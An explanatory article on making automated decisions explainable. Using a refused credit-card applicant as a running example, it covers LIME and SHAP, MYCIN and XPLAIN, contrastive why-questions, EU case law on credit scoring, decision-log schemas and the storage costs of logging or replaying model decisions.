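# Recording AI decisions so that they can be explained: ante-hoc explanation, decision logs and large decision spaces

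## What it means to build an explanation in before the decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the part of computer science concerned with giving people usable reasons for what automated systems do. Its methods fall roughly into two families. A post-hoc method produces the explanation after the decision, using a separate technique that probes or approximates the system. With an ante-hoc method, the designers fix the content of the explanation when they build the system, or the system records it while it decides. *Human-Aligned Deep Learning* (Carloni, 2025) also calls the ante-hoc approach "explaining by design". Much of the difficulty of the subject arises because people who use an ante-hoc method have to choose what to keep before anyone asks a question.

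Suppose a woman applies to her bank for a credit card. An automated system reads the income, job and address on her form and obtains her credit score, 580, from a credit agency. A statistical model inside the system uses these facts to estimate a 31 per cent chance that she will fail to repay. The bank's limit is 20 per cent, so the system rejects her application without any employee looking at the file. Three weeks later she writes to the bank to ask why it refused her.

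The decision here is the refusal. The system could instead have approved the card, approved it with a lower spending limit, or passed the file to a member of staff. Its decision space is far larger, covering every choice it could make across all the applicants, scores and sequences of steps it could meet, including whether to retry or go on without a score when the agency's server does not respond. A decision log is a record, written as the system runs, of what it received, considered and did. For this applicant, the log might hold her form, the score and the time it arrived, the version of the model, the 31 per cent, the limit and the refusal.

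A log of that sort is raw material for an explanation. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) defines an explanation as a human-readable description of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. It should also let an observer work out how much a given input influenced the result. By that standard, even an accurate account of the bank's general lending policy does not explain the refusal.

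Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation states what produced the decision. If the bank tells her that her income was too low, but the system would have refused anyone with a score of 580, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Doshi-Velez and colleagues propose a version that an outsider can test, called counterfactual faithfulness. An applicant who is told that income was the determining factor may reasonably expect to get the loan if their income then rises. The test is practical because it needs only inputs and outputs, but for the same reason it is weaker than it looks. Sheh and Monteath (2026) point out in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* that infinitely many explanations may fit the same finite set of decisions, while only one matches the process that produced them.

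Human decision-makers can usually wait to explain a decision until someone asks. A doctor who gave no reasons for a diagnosis can still supply them if the patient sues. Doshi-Velez and colleagues observe that AI systems do not automatically store the information needed for an explanation, and that discarding it saves space and protects privacy. But a system that does store its inputs, intermediate steps and outputs can store them exactly, whereas people are poor at reconstructing why they did something. The bank therefore has to decide what its system will store when designing it, while the manager of a human loan officer could have waited for a complaint before asking for reasons.

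### What "ante-hoc" can mean

Researchers use the word "ante-hoc" loosely. Sokol and Vogt (2023), in *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, call it overloaded and list several different meanings, including models that explain themselves and cases where the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation. Someone building the bank's system would benefit from distinguishing between a model simple enough to read, a record of the process, and an explanation produced with the decision, because each would give the refused applicant something different.

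The bank could replace its statistical model with a readable one, such as a scorecard that awards 20 points for an agency score between 550 and 600, 15 for an income like hers and 5 for a short time at the same address, with a pass mark of 55. She has 40. Given the card and her own entries, she can redo the sum and see that she would have passed with an agency score in a band worth 35 points. She cannot see where her agency score of 580 came from, or whether the bank was using this edition of the scorecard on the day she applied. A readable model is a general rule, so it can explain her refusal only if somebody has also kept her inputs.

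A process record fills that gap. It might show that the agency returned 580 for a person of her name at an address she left six years ago. Examining the model would not reveal this error, which is probably the most useful thing she could learn. But if the model is a large neural network, the record shows only her details going in and 31 per cent coming out, with nothing in between that a person can follow.

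The remaining arrangement is a system that gives a reason with each decision. *Black Box Explanation vs Explanation by Design*, by Pratesi, Guidotti and Sokol, describes it as a transparent model that returns an explanation with each prediction. The applicant would receive the refusal and a reason, such as "short credit history", in the same message. An explanation that arrives with the decision is not necessarily faithful to how the system made it. Developers can train a network to produce an explanation as an additional output, but Sheh and Monteath warn that nothing then guarantees that the explanation results from the same operation as the decision. The connection is closer when the system has to compute the decision from the stated reasons, as in a concept bottleneck, a network whose prediction passes through units that stand for named human concepts.

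### Working a reason out afterwards: LIME and SHAP

If the bank did none of this and has only its opaque model, it can still send the applicant an explanation. Two widely used methods can produce one.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It treats the bank's model as a function f that one can query but not open. The procedure starts by describing the application in components a person can understand, each either present or absent, such as "agency score below 600" or "income below 30,000". It then generates a large number of variants of the application by switching components off at random, runs every variant through f and notes the predicted risk. Each variant gets a weight according to how close it is to the real application. Finally the procedure fits a simple linear model g to these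 results by making the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here x is the real application, z is a variant, D is the distance between them, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as D increases. A cap on the number of components keeps g short enough to read. For the applicant, the output might be a large weight on the low agency score, a smaller one on the low income, and negligible weights on the rest.

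LIME is based on the idea that a surface too complicated to describe as a whole may be nearly flat around one point. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that where it isn't, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though one can measure how well the linear model g fits the variants and report the result. The random sampling adds further uncertainty, which *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines.

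Probing of this kind can still reveal things that nobody thought to record. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94 per cent accurate on data not used in training, so it would have appeared to work well in a log of inputs and outputs. But the explanation for one message showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which has nothing to do with either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those belonged to the atheism group.

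*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides the difference between the average prediction and the applicant's own prediction among the facts about her. Suppose the average predicted risk is 12 per cent and the model uses only two facts, agency score and income. The prediction averages 20 per cent among people with a score like hers and 16 per cent among people with an income like hers. With both facts included, her prediction is 31 per cent. If the score is added first, it raises the prediction by 8 points (from 12 to 20). If it is added after income, it raises the prediction by 15 points (from 16 to 31). SHAP averages the two orders, so the score contributes 11.5 points. Income adds 4 points if it comes first and 11 if it comes second, so it contributes 7.5. Together, the two contributions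 make up the 19 points between 12 and 31.

With M facts the same calculation runs over every subset S of the other facts:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

where f(S) is the expected prediction given only the facts in S. These are Shapley values, a formula from game theory for sharing out a joint gain among players. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive division meets three conditions together. The shares must add up to the prediction, an absent fact must get nothing, and if the model changes so that a fact contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs, its share must not fall. The price is computation. Twenty facts already give about a million subsets, and *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes the exact calculation as NP-hard, which in practice means that it becomes unmanageable as facts are added. Working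 versions therefore estimate the values, often by assuming that the facts vary independently of one another. In lending, where low incomes and low scores tend to go together, that assumption brings in combinations that hardly occur among real applicants.

LIME's weights summarise how the model responds to variants of her application, most of which nobody submitted, and don't show the path the computation took in her own case. SHAP's 11.5 points don't show that the score counted for almost twice as much in combination with her low income as it did alone, which she might well want to know. Both methods, used as here on the model's risk estimate, explain only that estimate. They don't cover the 20 per cent limit that turned the risk into a refusal, the agency's grounds for her score of 580, or any lower spending limit that the system tried and dropped, because these all lie outside f. Both methods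 also need the model and the inputs as they stood on the day of the decision. If the bank has since retrained its model and kept no copy of the old one, running LIME will show how the new model would have treated her.

### MYCIN, XPLAIN and the reason nobody wrote down

The idea of recording the material for an explanation while a system runs is some forty years older than LIME. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN to advise physicians on infections and antibiotics. It was an expert system, a program that applies if-then rules taken from human specialists. Its explanations began as a debugging aid. According to the project's own history, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, an early command displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP, and the team saw that showing the same rule in English would partly justify the program's questions to a physician. Over the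 next two years, this command grew into two, WHY and HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how MYCIN built a "history tree" during a consultation. Each node recorded a goal, such as identifying an organism, and how the program had pursued it, either by asking the physician or by trying rules. The tree also recorded whether each rule had succeeded and, if not, why it had failed. In one consultation, the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. MYCIN displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category, and lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is rod-shaped and gram-negative. It then prints the rule it is working on: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, for the enterobacteriaceae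 family. A second WHY moves up one level of the tree, to the goal for which MYCIN needs the category. HOW moves down the tree, and for the gram stain it ends at the physician's answer to question 11.

MYCIN combined a readable model with a process record. Its rules used 60 basic elements, each with an English template, so the program could state any rule it had used in words. The record, a tree, also included the rules that had failed, so a physician could ask why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus and learn what had blocked the rules that would have identified it.

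Problems appeared when William Clancey tried to teach medical students from the same rules. One rule was, in effect, that a patient under eight should not get tetracycline. MYCIN could report that it had used this rule but could not justify it. Clancey explains in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth, and that the rule base omitted this chain of causes because the program prescribed correctly without it. MYCIN often could not explain the order of its questions either. A student might look for a diagnostic strategy behind the order when the program had simply tried its rules in numerical sequence.

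William Swartout found the same gap in MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that set doses of a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. In the spring of 1979 he had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, which it could answer by translating its code into English. Others asked for a justification, such as why the dose should be temporarily reduced. The program could report that it set a reduction factor of 0.75 when serum calcium was above 10, but it could not explain that high calcium, like digitalis itself, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. Its trace also included bookkeeping steps, which Swartout, in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, thought more likely to confuse a physician than to help. He compared the situation to baking from a recipe, which a cook can do successfully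 without knowing what the baking powder is for.

One remedy was to write the justifications by hand and store them as text, but programmers must then foresee every question, and the text can stop matching the code when people edit them separately. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) instead recorded the reasoning behind the program's design. Its automatic programmer wrote the advisor from two bodies of knowledge. A domain model held facts, such as that raised calcium can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm. A set of domain principles held methods, such as giving less of a drug when a finding in the patient worsens the drug's harmful effect. Starting from the goal "administer digitalis", the programmer broke each goal into more specific ones until it reached steps a computer could execute, and it kept the whole tree of refinements. When a physician asked why the dose had gone down, the system looked up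 the current step in that tree and found the principle and the medical fact behind it.

This worked for major portions of one advisor. It also requires someone to state the underlying knowledge in full, which experts may not be able to do readily. Clancey reports that physicians very often could not explain why the rules they believed and followed were correct. Ten years later, in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), he regarded such justifications as design rationales written after the fact, useful to later readers who want to understand or improve a rule. He no longer considered them objective documentation of a rule's correctness.

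The refused applicant could face the same problem. A good log shows that the system compared 31 with the limit of 20, but not why the limit is 20. Somebody at the bank chose that limit, perhaps after a year of heavy losses, and unless they wrote the reason down, no record of individual decisions will contain it. Recording the reason takes little work, since the bank needs to write it only once for each change of the limit, however many people apply.

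### Where the two classes run together

When a readable model is large enough, a person or a program must process it before anyone can understand it. This makes it less different from a model that has to be probed after the fact. Suppose the bank uses a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that leads each applicant to a verdict. An applicant can take in a seven-node tree at a glance. A balanced tree with 4,095 nodes has 2,048 possible endings, and nobody can hold all of it in mind, even though every test is in plain view. Sokol and Vogt use the large tree as their example of a model that is transparent but no longer interpretable.

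The applicant's path through the decision tree consists of eleven tests, and the program can extract them without adding anything that isn't in the tree. If the last test leads to a refusal and its other branch leads to an approval, the program can also state exactly what would have changed the result. Sokol and Vogt call such insights endogenous because they come directly from the model and use its own features. Exogenous insights depend on a separate explanatory model or a different representation of the data. On this view, the source of the information matters more than when someone retrieves it. A path extracted from the tree three weeks later is still an ante-hoc explanation, because the design had already fixed its content. A set of twenty rules that roughly imitates the tree is post-hoc, even if the bank prepares it in advance.

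An explanation can be extracted truthfully and still not be understood. Sokol and Vogt cite an experiment by Bell and colleagues in which people who looked at a decision tree tended to assume that the attribute in the top node was the most important, which it may not be. Sheh and Monteath give a more extreme example, in which the true boundary between two classes is the line y = x. A decision tree can test only one quantity at a time, so it approximates the diagonal with a staircase of if-then rules, from which a human reader learns about as much as from the weights of a neural network. Similarly, a process record that dumped the computer's memory after every instruction would be perfectly faithful but, for all but trivial programs, useless to anyone asking why the program made a decision.

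Post-hoc methods can also blur the distinction between ante-hoc and post-hoc explanation. For a linear model whose inputs vary independently, Lundberg and Lee show that an input's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. The post-hoc method then returns what could already be read from the model. LIME and SHAP also need the original inputs and the original model, so if the bank wants to use them next year to explain today's decisions, it has to save both now. Doshi-Velez and colleagues recommend storing data from each decision so that someone can reconstruct and probe it later.

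## Listing the questions the record must answer

Designers of a decision log must choose its log schema, the list of events and fields it will hold, before the system makes its first decision. If the bank's schema has no field for the address that the credit agency matched, the log will not show that an old address was behind the score of 580. It therefore makes sense to start from the questions that people are likely to ask and work back to the fields. Designers who start from whatever the software already produces are likely to record bookkeeping steps like those in the Digitalis Therapy Advisor's trace.

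### Why P rather than Q

People who ask why something happened rarely want to know everything that led to it. In *The Scientific Image*, van Fraassen (1980) gives the example of a road death. A physician gives the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a defect in the brakes and a civic planner as the tall shrubbery at the turning. All of them may be right, but van Fraassen argues that their answers cannot simply be added together, because each person holds fixed what another varies. The planner takes the brakes as given and means that the accident need not have happened without the shrubbery, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and means that better brakes would have prevented the accident.

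A question can also leave unstated which alternative the questioner has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple rather than some other fruit, or why he ate it rather than handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the second question. Van Fraassen therefore holds that an account explains a fact P only relative to a contrast class, which is the set of alternatives to P that the questioner has in mind, and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of factor counts as an answer. The two readings of the question about Adam differ in their contrast class, while the physician and the planner differ over relevance.

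*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveyed more than 250 social science publications on explanation and brought this account to computer science. Following the philosopher Peter Lipton, Miller calls P the fact and Q the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind and usually expected. Suppose Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That is a good answer if the foil is leaving the door closed, but a poor one if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot was a reason to do either. Lipton's test, which *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes, is that the answer must cite a cause of P that has no corresponding event in the history of not-Q.

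Such a test is useful because van Fraassen's scheme may be too permissive. Kitcher and Salmon object that without some constraint on the scheme, any answer could count as an explanation, and that adding the necessary constraints would commit him to an objective virtue of theories, which he does not accept. For a log designer, this means that the questioner may choose the contrast but not the causes. The bank cannot tell the applicant that her income was decisive merely because she is interested in income.

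Contrast can also make an answer much shorter. Miller notes that to explain why a program labelled a picture as a beetle and not a spider, it is enough to say that the animal has six legs, without mentioning its eyes or wings. Lipton argues that a full answer to "why P rather than not-P?" must give all the causes of P. Contrastive questions are difficult for a designer because a single event may have infinitely many foils, and people often leave theirs unstated. Sensible foils tend to resemble the fact, so a designer can begin with the outcomes that nearly happened. *Contrastive Explanation* gives the example that people are more likely to ask "why crow rather than magpie?" than "why crow rather than emu?".

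Van Bouwel and Weber, whose work Miller reports, deny that every why-question has a foil. They hold that people sometimes ask about a plain fact out of curiosity, and that answering them takes an unbroken chain of causes over time. An auditor who wants to know how an application moved through the bank is asking this kind of question. The schema has to serve the auditor as well as the applicant, so the designer cannot drop a step from the log just because it makes no difference to any likely foil.

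### Three foils for one refusal

Van Bouwel and Weber sort contrastive questions by what they compare. A question may compare two properties one thing could have had, two different things, or the same thing at two times. The woman whose application the bank refused could ask all three kinds of question about the refusal.

She might ask, "Why did you refuse me rather than give me a lower spending limit?" Suppose that whenever the estimated risk is above 20 per cent, the system runs the model again for a card with a £500 spending limit. In her case this gives 26 per cent, which is still too high. She needs to know this second figure, because the original estimate would have been 31 per cent even if the bank had offered her the smaller card.

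She might instead ask, "Why did you refuse me when you approved my brother?" Suppose he earns the same as she does and the agency gave him a score of 690. The answer is now the difference in their agency scores. Her income also raised her estimated risk, but it doesn't explain why the bank treated them differently, because his is the same. To give this answer, the bank needs both records, with the same fields in each, and her brother's permission to use his.

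A question that compares two people does not always have an answer. Van Fraassen discusses a mayor with paresis, a disease that follows untreated syphilis. If the mayor's mother asks why he has it and her other sons do not, his syphilis explains it. But if everyone in his country club has also had untreated syphilis, nothing can be cited to explain why he has paresis and the other members do not. The bank would be in a similar position if it found two applicants with identical entries and opposite outcomes, though it should first suspect that its log had left out a difference between them.

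Or suppose she held the same card two years ago and has since closed it. She asks, "Why did you refuse me now when you approved me then?" Her income, job and score have not changed, but the bank has lowered its limit from 35 to 20 per cent after a year of heavy losses. No fact about her explains the change, and a log of applicants' details alone would show the same application twice with different results.

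The figures in these answers may not be enough by themselves. Miller also found that people are less satisfied with probabilities than with causes. If the bank writes that her risk at £500 was 26 per cent, she is likely to ask what made it so high, and the answer depends on the inputs and the model.

### What a lender must explain under EU law

The EU's highest court has considered a refusal much like hers. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. It relied on an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" to obtain her score. The score it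 sent her suggested very good credit standing, which did not fit the refusal.

In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information was insufficient, but the company supplied nothing more. CK went to another court to enforce the ruling, and that court asked an expert what the company had to hand over. The expert's list, which resembles a log schema, included the personal data used for each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. To let her check all this, the expert also wanted a list of scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers.

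The Court of Justice of the European Union took a different approach in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), holding that CK has a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. A company must explain the processing even if it is complex. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the material to the supervisory authority or court, which decides how much CK may see.

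The Court of Justice also suggested that the Austrian court could find an explanation adequate if the company told CK how far different personal data would have led to a different result. The judgment presents this as one option, and the Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), likewise says it "could" be appropriate. A legal commentary, *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), instead says every explanation must include this information.

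So a complete log is not yet an explanation. If the bank posted the applicant every entry about her refused card, she would have the detailed description of steps that the court found inadequate. Miller, drawing on psychology, similarly argues that extracting and displaying a chain of causes does not amount to giving an explanation, although a person might work one out from it. Van Fraassen imagines an omniscient being who has all the information needed to answer any request. Even that information would not be an explanation in itself, because something explains only in relation to a question.

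The bank still needs the log, because the law requires it to explain the procedure "actually applied". The Court of Justice added that if CK's real profile differed from the result the company gave her, the company must explain the difference. It can hardly do so unless it has kept the real profile or can reproduce it. The ruling governs what companies must tell people, and other laws require some companies to keep logs.

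### Two ways of collecting the questions

Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design*, begin with the rules that an organisation has to follow. They give the work to a "legal engineer", who sits between the compliance staff and the programmers and turns broad duties into specific ones. A duty to inform people about the logic of a decision might become a duty to tell the applicant whether a particular piece of data contributed to it. The legal engineer then describes each explanation along nine dimensions. For the letter to the refused applicant, the result might look like this:

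| Dimension | What it settles | Entry for the refused card |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Whether the requirement comes from law, official guidance or internal policy | Law |
| Timing | Whether the explanation comes before or after what it explains | After the decision |
| Autonomy | Whether the organisation sends it unprompted or on request | Unprompted, with the refusal |
| Trigger | The event that sets it off | The refusal |
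| Content | What it must include, and which parts are personal or confidential | Her data and the main reasons, but not the model's weights |
| Scope | Whether it fits one case or many | This application only |
| Explainability goal | What the recipient should be able to understand or do | Understand the reasons and contest them |
| Intended recipient | Who will read it | The applicant |
| Criticality | Whether it is mandatory or only recommended | Mandatory |

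The timing entry covers only when the bank sends the explanation, not whether the explanation is ante-hoc or post-hoc. The source entry needs regular review because laws change. Tsakalakis and colleagues point to the EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit, which lets borrowers request a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment. National laws implementing it apply from 20 November 2026, so a schema that a lender designed a few years earlier may not cover them.

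Content is the dimension that leads most directly to log fields. Drawing on guidance from the UK regulator, Tsakalakis and colleagues say that an explanation of a decision made without human involvement should at least cover the information the system took into account, the rationale, the key decision points, any alternatives considered and why the organisation did not prefer them, and how to request a review or appeal. Explaining the alternatives in effect requires recording foils. But in their worked example of a bank loan, they assign this item to administrators, business analysts and auditors, not to the applicant. If Miller is right about how people ask questions, applicants need it at least as much as those groups do.

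The evidence for the typology comes from two small pilot studies, one on loan applications and one on the allocation of school places in the UK. The researchers added dimensions until further rounds produced no new ones, but they do not call the result exhaustive. They worked with experts from industry partners, so the method should be good at finding questions that arise from law and company policy, but may be weaker on questions that only a disappointed applicant would think of.

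The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), starts from kinds of explanation instead. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* distinguishes six:

- A rationale explanation gives the reasons for a decision in non-technical language.
- A responsibility explanation covers who developed and manages the system, and whom to contact for a human review.
- A data explanation covers which data went into the decision and how the system used them.
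- A fairness explanation covers the steps taken against bias, and whether this person received equitable treatment.
- A safety and performance explanation covers accuracy, reliability and security.
- An impact explanation covers the effects of the system on individuals and on society.

The ICO divides each kind of explanation into a process-based part, about how the organisation designed and ran the system, and an outcome-based part, about the particular decision. This division helps in designing a schema, because outcome-based explanations need entries for every applicant, such as the score of 580 and the agency that supplied it. For most process-based explanations, the bank can write a document once and revise it when the system changes, so details such as the name of the team that reviews refusals don't have to be repeated in every entry.

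The ICO's *Select priority explanations by considering the domain, use case and impact* advises organisations to choose among the six types of explanation before design begins, or before procurement if they are buying the system. Rationale and responsibility normally come first. Others depend on the sector, such as fairness for a program that filters job applications, or safety and performance for one that helps radiologists to find cancer. The ICO concedes that this choice is inexact and that some people will benefit from explanations the organisation did not prioritise. It also notes on both pages that the data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 are now in force, so a designer should check the guidance's references to the GDPR against the amended law.

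Neither method requires the bank to ask rejected applicants what they wanted to know, though old complaint letters would be an easy place to look. Miller cites user studies by Lim and Dey in which "Why not ...?" was a common form of question, and a list drawn only from legislation could easily miss such questions.

### What one missing field does to a log

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove a short proposition about structural policies, which are rules that a machine can check against a record. It covers what happens when a designer leaves something out of the record. They wrote it for language-model agents, programs in which a language model uses software tools to carry out tasks, but it applies to any log.

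Suppose the bank has a rule against refusing anyone based on an agency score more than 30 days old. Checking whether the bank followed the rule requires the outcome, the date of the decision and the date the agency calculated the score. The bank logs the first two and the time the score arrived, but not the date the agency calculated it.

Call the policy π, the set of fields it requires F(π), and the log L. Let S(π) be the steps whose entries could help to decide the policy, and assume that there is at least one. For each step s, let R(s, L) be the set of fields about s that someone can recover from the log. The proposition is:

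If some field f in F(π) is missing from R(s, L) for every step s in S(π), then π(L) = ⊥.

The symbol ⊥ means "undecidable from the record", a third possible verdict alongside "comply" and "violate". The proof takes three steps:

1. By definition, an auditor can decide π only if the recovered fields, taken together, include every required one: F(π) ⊆ ⋃ R(s, L), where the union runs over all s in S(π).
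2. The field f is in none of the sets R(s, L), so it is not in their union.
3. But f is in F(π). The inclusion in step 1 therefore fails, and π(L) = ⊥.

The number of logged events does not affect this. If the bank logs another million events without the calculation date, it adds a million sets that lack f, so the union still lacks f.

Nian and colleagues say that their result is not deep, and it depends mostly on what "required" means. Two hypothetical refusals show what the word has to mean. One is based on a score that the agency calculated yesterday and the other on a score that is 90 days old, but both leave identical entries in the log. Any check that uses only the log must reach the same verdict on both, so it gets one of them wrong. A field is required if, without it, two cases that need different verdicts could leave the same log. The calculation date would not be required if the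 agency always calculated a score at the moment of the request and the bank had that in writing, because the arrival time would then do just as well.

The proposition does not cover a rule such as "treat applicants fairly", which no program can check. It does not mention why-questions either, but the same reasoning applies to them. When the difference between fact and foil lies in something nobody recorded, the log looks the same whichever answer is true. Later analysis cannot recover a field that left no trace, although Nian and colleagues note that it can sometimes infer missing information from what survives, such as a text's author from its style.

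### A schema for the refused card

Working back from six questions, the bank might arrive at the following schema.

| Question | Likely questioner | Fields needed |
|---|---|---|
| Why did you refuse me rather than approve me? | Applicant | Every input as the model received it; model version; estimated risk; limit in force |
| Why not a lower spending limit? | Applicant | Each spending limit tried; estimated risk at each; the rule for when to stop trying |
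| Is the score of 580 really mine? | Applicant | Name and address sent to the agency; name and address it matched; score; agency's reference number |
| Why refuse me now when you approved me two years ago? | Applicant | Inputs, model version and limit for both applications; reason for each change of model or limit |
| Who chose the limit, and who can review my case? | Applicant or regulator | Person responsible for the limit; review team; whether any employee saw the file |
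| Did any refusal rest on a score more than 30 days old? | Auditor | Outcome; date of decision; date on which the agency calculated the score |

Several fields help answer more than one question. The bank can also use the inputs and model version from the top row, along with a stored copy of that model, to run the model again with a higher income and tell the applicant whether the result would have changed. The Court of Justice suggested this kind of answer, and the bank does not have to store it in advance. The question about her brother also needs no new fields, only access to his entries.

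To compare two applications made two years apart, the bank must keep the older one for at least two years. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that full audit records can conflict with the privacy-law principle that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need, and they do not resolve the conflict. The bank may reasonably decide to delete old applications sooner and accept that it will be unable to answer the question that depends on this comparison.

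The schema would not let the bank answer a question that an applicant could easily ask. Suppose a pharmacist who covers for absent colleagues typed "locum pharmacist" on the form. Before the model runs, the bank's software converts each job title into one of twelve categories, and hers became "temporary worker". The log holds only the inputs the model received, so it includes the category but not what she typed. If she asks, "Why did you treat me as a temporary worker rather than as a pharmacist?", the bank cannot tell whether she chose that category herself, the software assigned it or an employee entered it by mistake. She may remember what she typed, but the bank cannot check it. A field for the applicant's own words would take up only a few bytes, but adding it now would help only people who apply later.

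## How large the decision space is, and what can be stored or recomputed

An extra field takes up little space, but whether the bank can record everything depends on what "everything" means. It could mean the path the system took, the alternatives open to it at each step, the full tree of paths it could have taken, or the computation inside the model that made the choices. People often confuse these four when they call a decision space too large to log. Almost any system can store the path and the alternatives, but no disk could hold the full tree for even a modest task.

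### Paths, alternatives and the full tree

The refusal itself took only a few steps. Suppose that the applicant complains, and the bank gives her complaint to a language-model agent to investigate. At each step the agent chooses one of 20 actions, such as querying the credit agency, opening an old application or passing the case to an employee. It closes the case after 30 steps. With b options at each of d steps, the counts are:

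| What to record | Entries needed | With b = 20 and d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The path taken | d | 30 |
| The alternatives at each step | b × d | 600 |
| The full tree of possible paths | bᵈ | about 10³⁹ |

The last figure, 20³⁰, is about 10³⁹. A machine writing a billion entries a second would need about 3 × 10²² years to list them all. More storage hardly helps, because each extra step makes the tree 20 times larger, so a thousand times as much disk space would cover only two more steps.

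The bank can answer many questions without the tree. For example, the applicant may ask why the agent closed her case rather than passing it to an employee. The log lists both options among the 20 for the last step, and it can include any score the agent gave to each. The 600 entries don't show what would have happened after the options the agent rejected. Listing the 20 options that would have followed each alternative takes 12,000 entries, and going one step further takes 240,000. Somebody would also have to simulate these steps, since the agent never tried them. Some planning programs avoid much of this work by storing the part of the tree they searched and extending it when a question arises.

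A fixed menu of 20 actions is a simplification. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and picks each one from its whole vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 128,000, an output of 10,000 tokens involves 1.28 billion alternatives, most of them unlikely to be chosen. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored probabilities for only the five most likely tokens at each position, which was enough to measure how close each choice had been. For the same 10,000-token output, that would be 50,000 entries. A decision log could also store only the most likely alternatives, because people tend to ask about outcomes that nearly happened.

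### The computation inside the model

A neural network passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer hands the next one a vector of numbers, its activations. Take an illustrative network with 80 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and 2 bytes per number. Keeping one vector per layer takes

80 × 8,192 × 2 = 1,310,720 bytes,

or about 1.3 MB per token. For 10,000 tokens that is about 13 GB. The text itself, at roughly 4 bytes a token, takes about 40 KB, so the activations need more than 300,000 times as much space. Even this leaves out the intermediate results that each layer computes on the way to its output.

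Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, store activations in bulk to train sparse autoencoders. These are small networks that break activations down into features that a person can sometimes recognise. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes doing this for two of Google's open models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For 8 billion tokens of text, the activations from all the layers studied in both models took up about 17 pebibytes (19 petabytes). That is about 2.4 MB per token, so a 10,000-token decision would need 24 GB. The follow-up project, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers models of up to 27 billion parameters and involved storing about 110 petabytes of data.

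Other projects have looked for ways to store less. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), a token of text took 2 bytes and its activations 8 kilobytes, so the project generated activations as needed instead of storing them. *CLT-Forge* (2026) compresses stored activations, which typically take several terabytes. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) reduced storage by a factor of 8 to 64 by training repeatedly on a smaller set of activations. That method would not help the bank, which needs the activations from one applicant's decision and can't substitute a sample of others.

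*Gemma Scope* calculates that storing activations for 10 to 100 days is typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. This favours storage for researchers, who read the same activations many times, but a bank will probably never look at most of its decisions again. If storing a decision's activations until the deadline for complaints costs a tenth as much as regenerating them, and one applicant in a thousand complains, regenerating them only when an applicant complains would cost a hundredth as much as storing them all.

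### Replaying the decision

The main solution is therefore replay, which means running a past decision again from its stored inputs, settings and software versions. The bank keeps what the model received, a copy of each model version and the random seed, a number from which a program generates all its random choices. It should be able to recompute everything else from these. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per parameter, about as much as the activations from one long decision, but the bank needs only one copy for all the decisions that version made.

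The bank can easily replay the small risk model that scored the applicant, because the model runs on the bank's own computers from a short list of inputs. An agent is harder to replay because much of its work depends on outside systems. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which it receives frozen responses. If the credit agency has since raised the applicant's score to 640, a live rerun may approve her, which would do little to explain why the bank refused her before.

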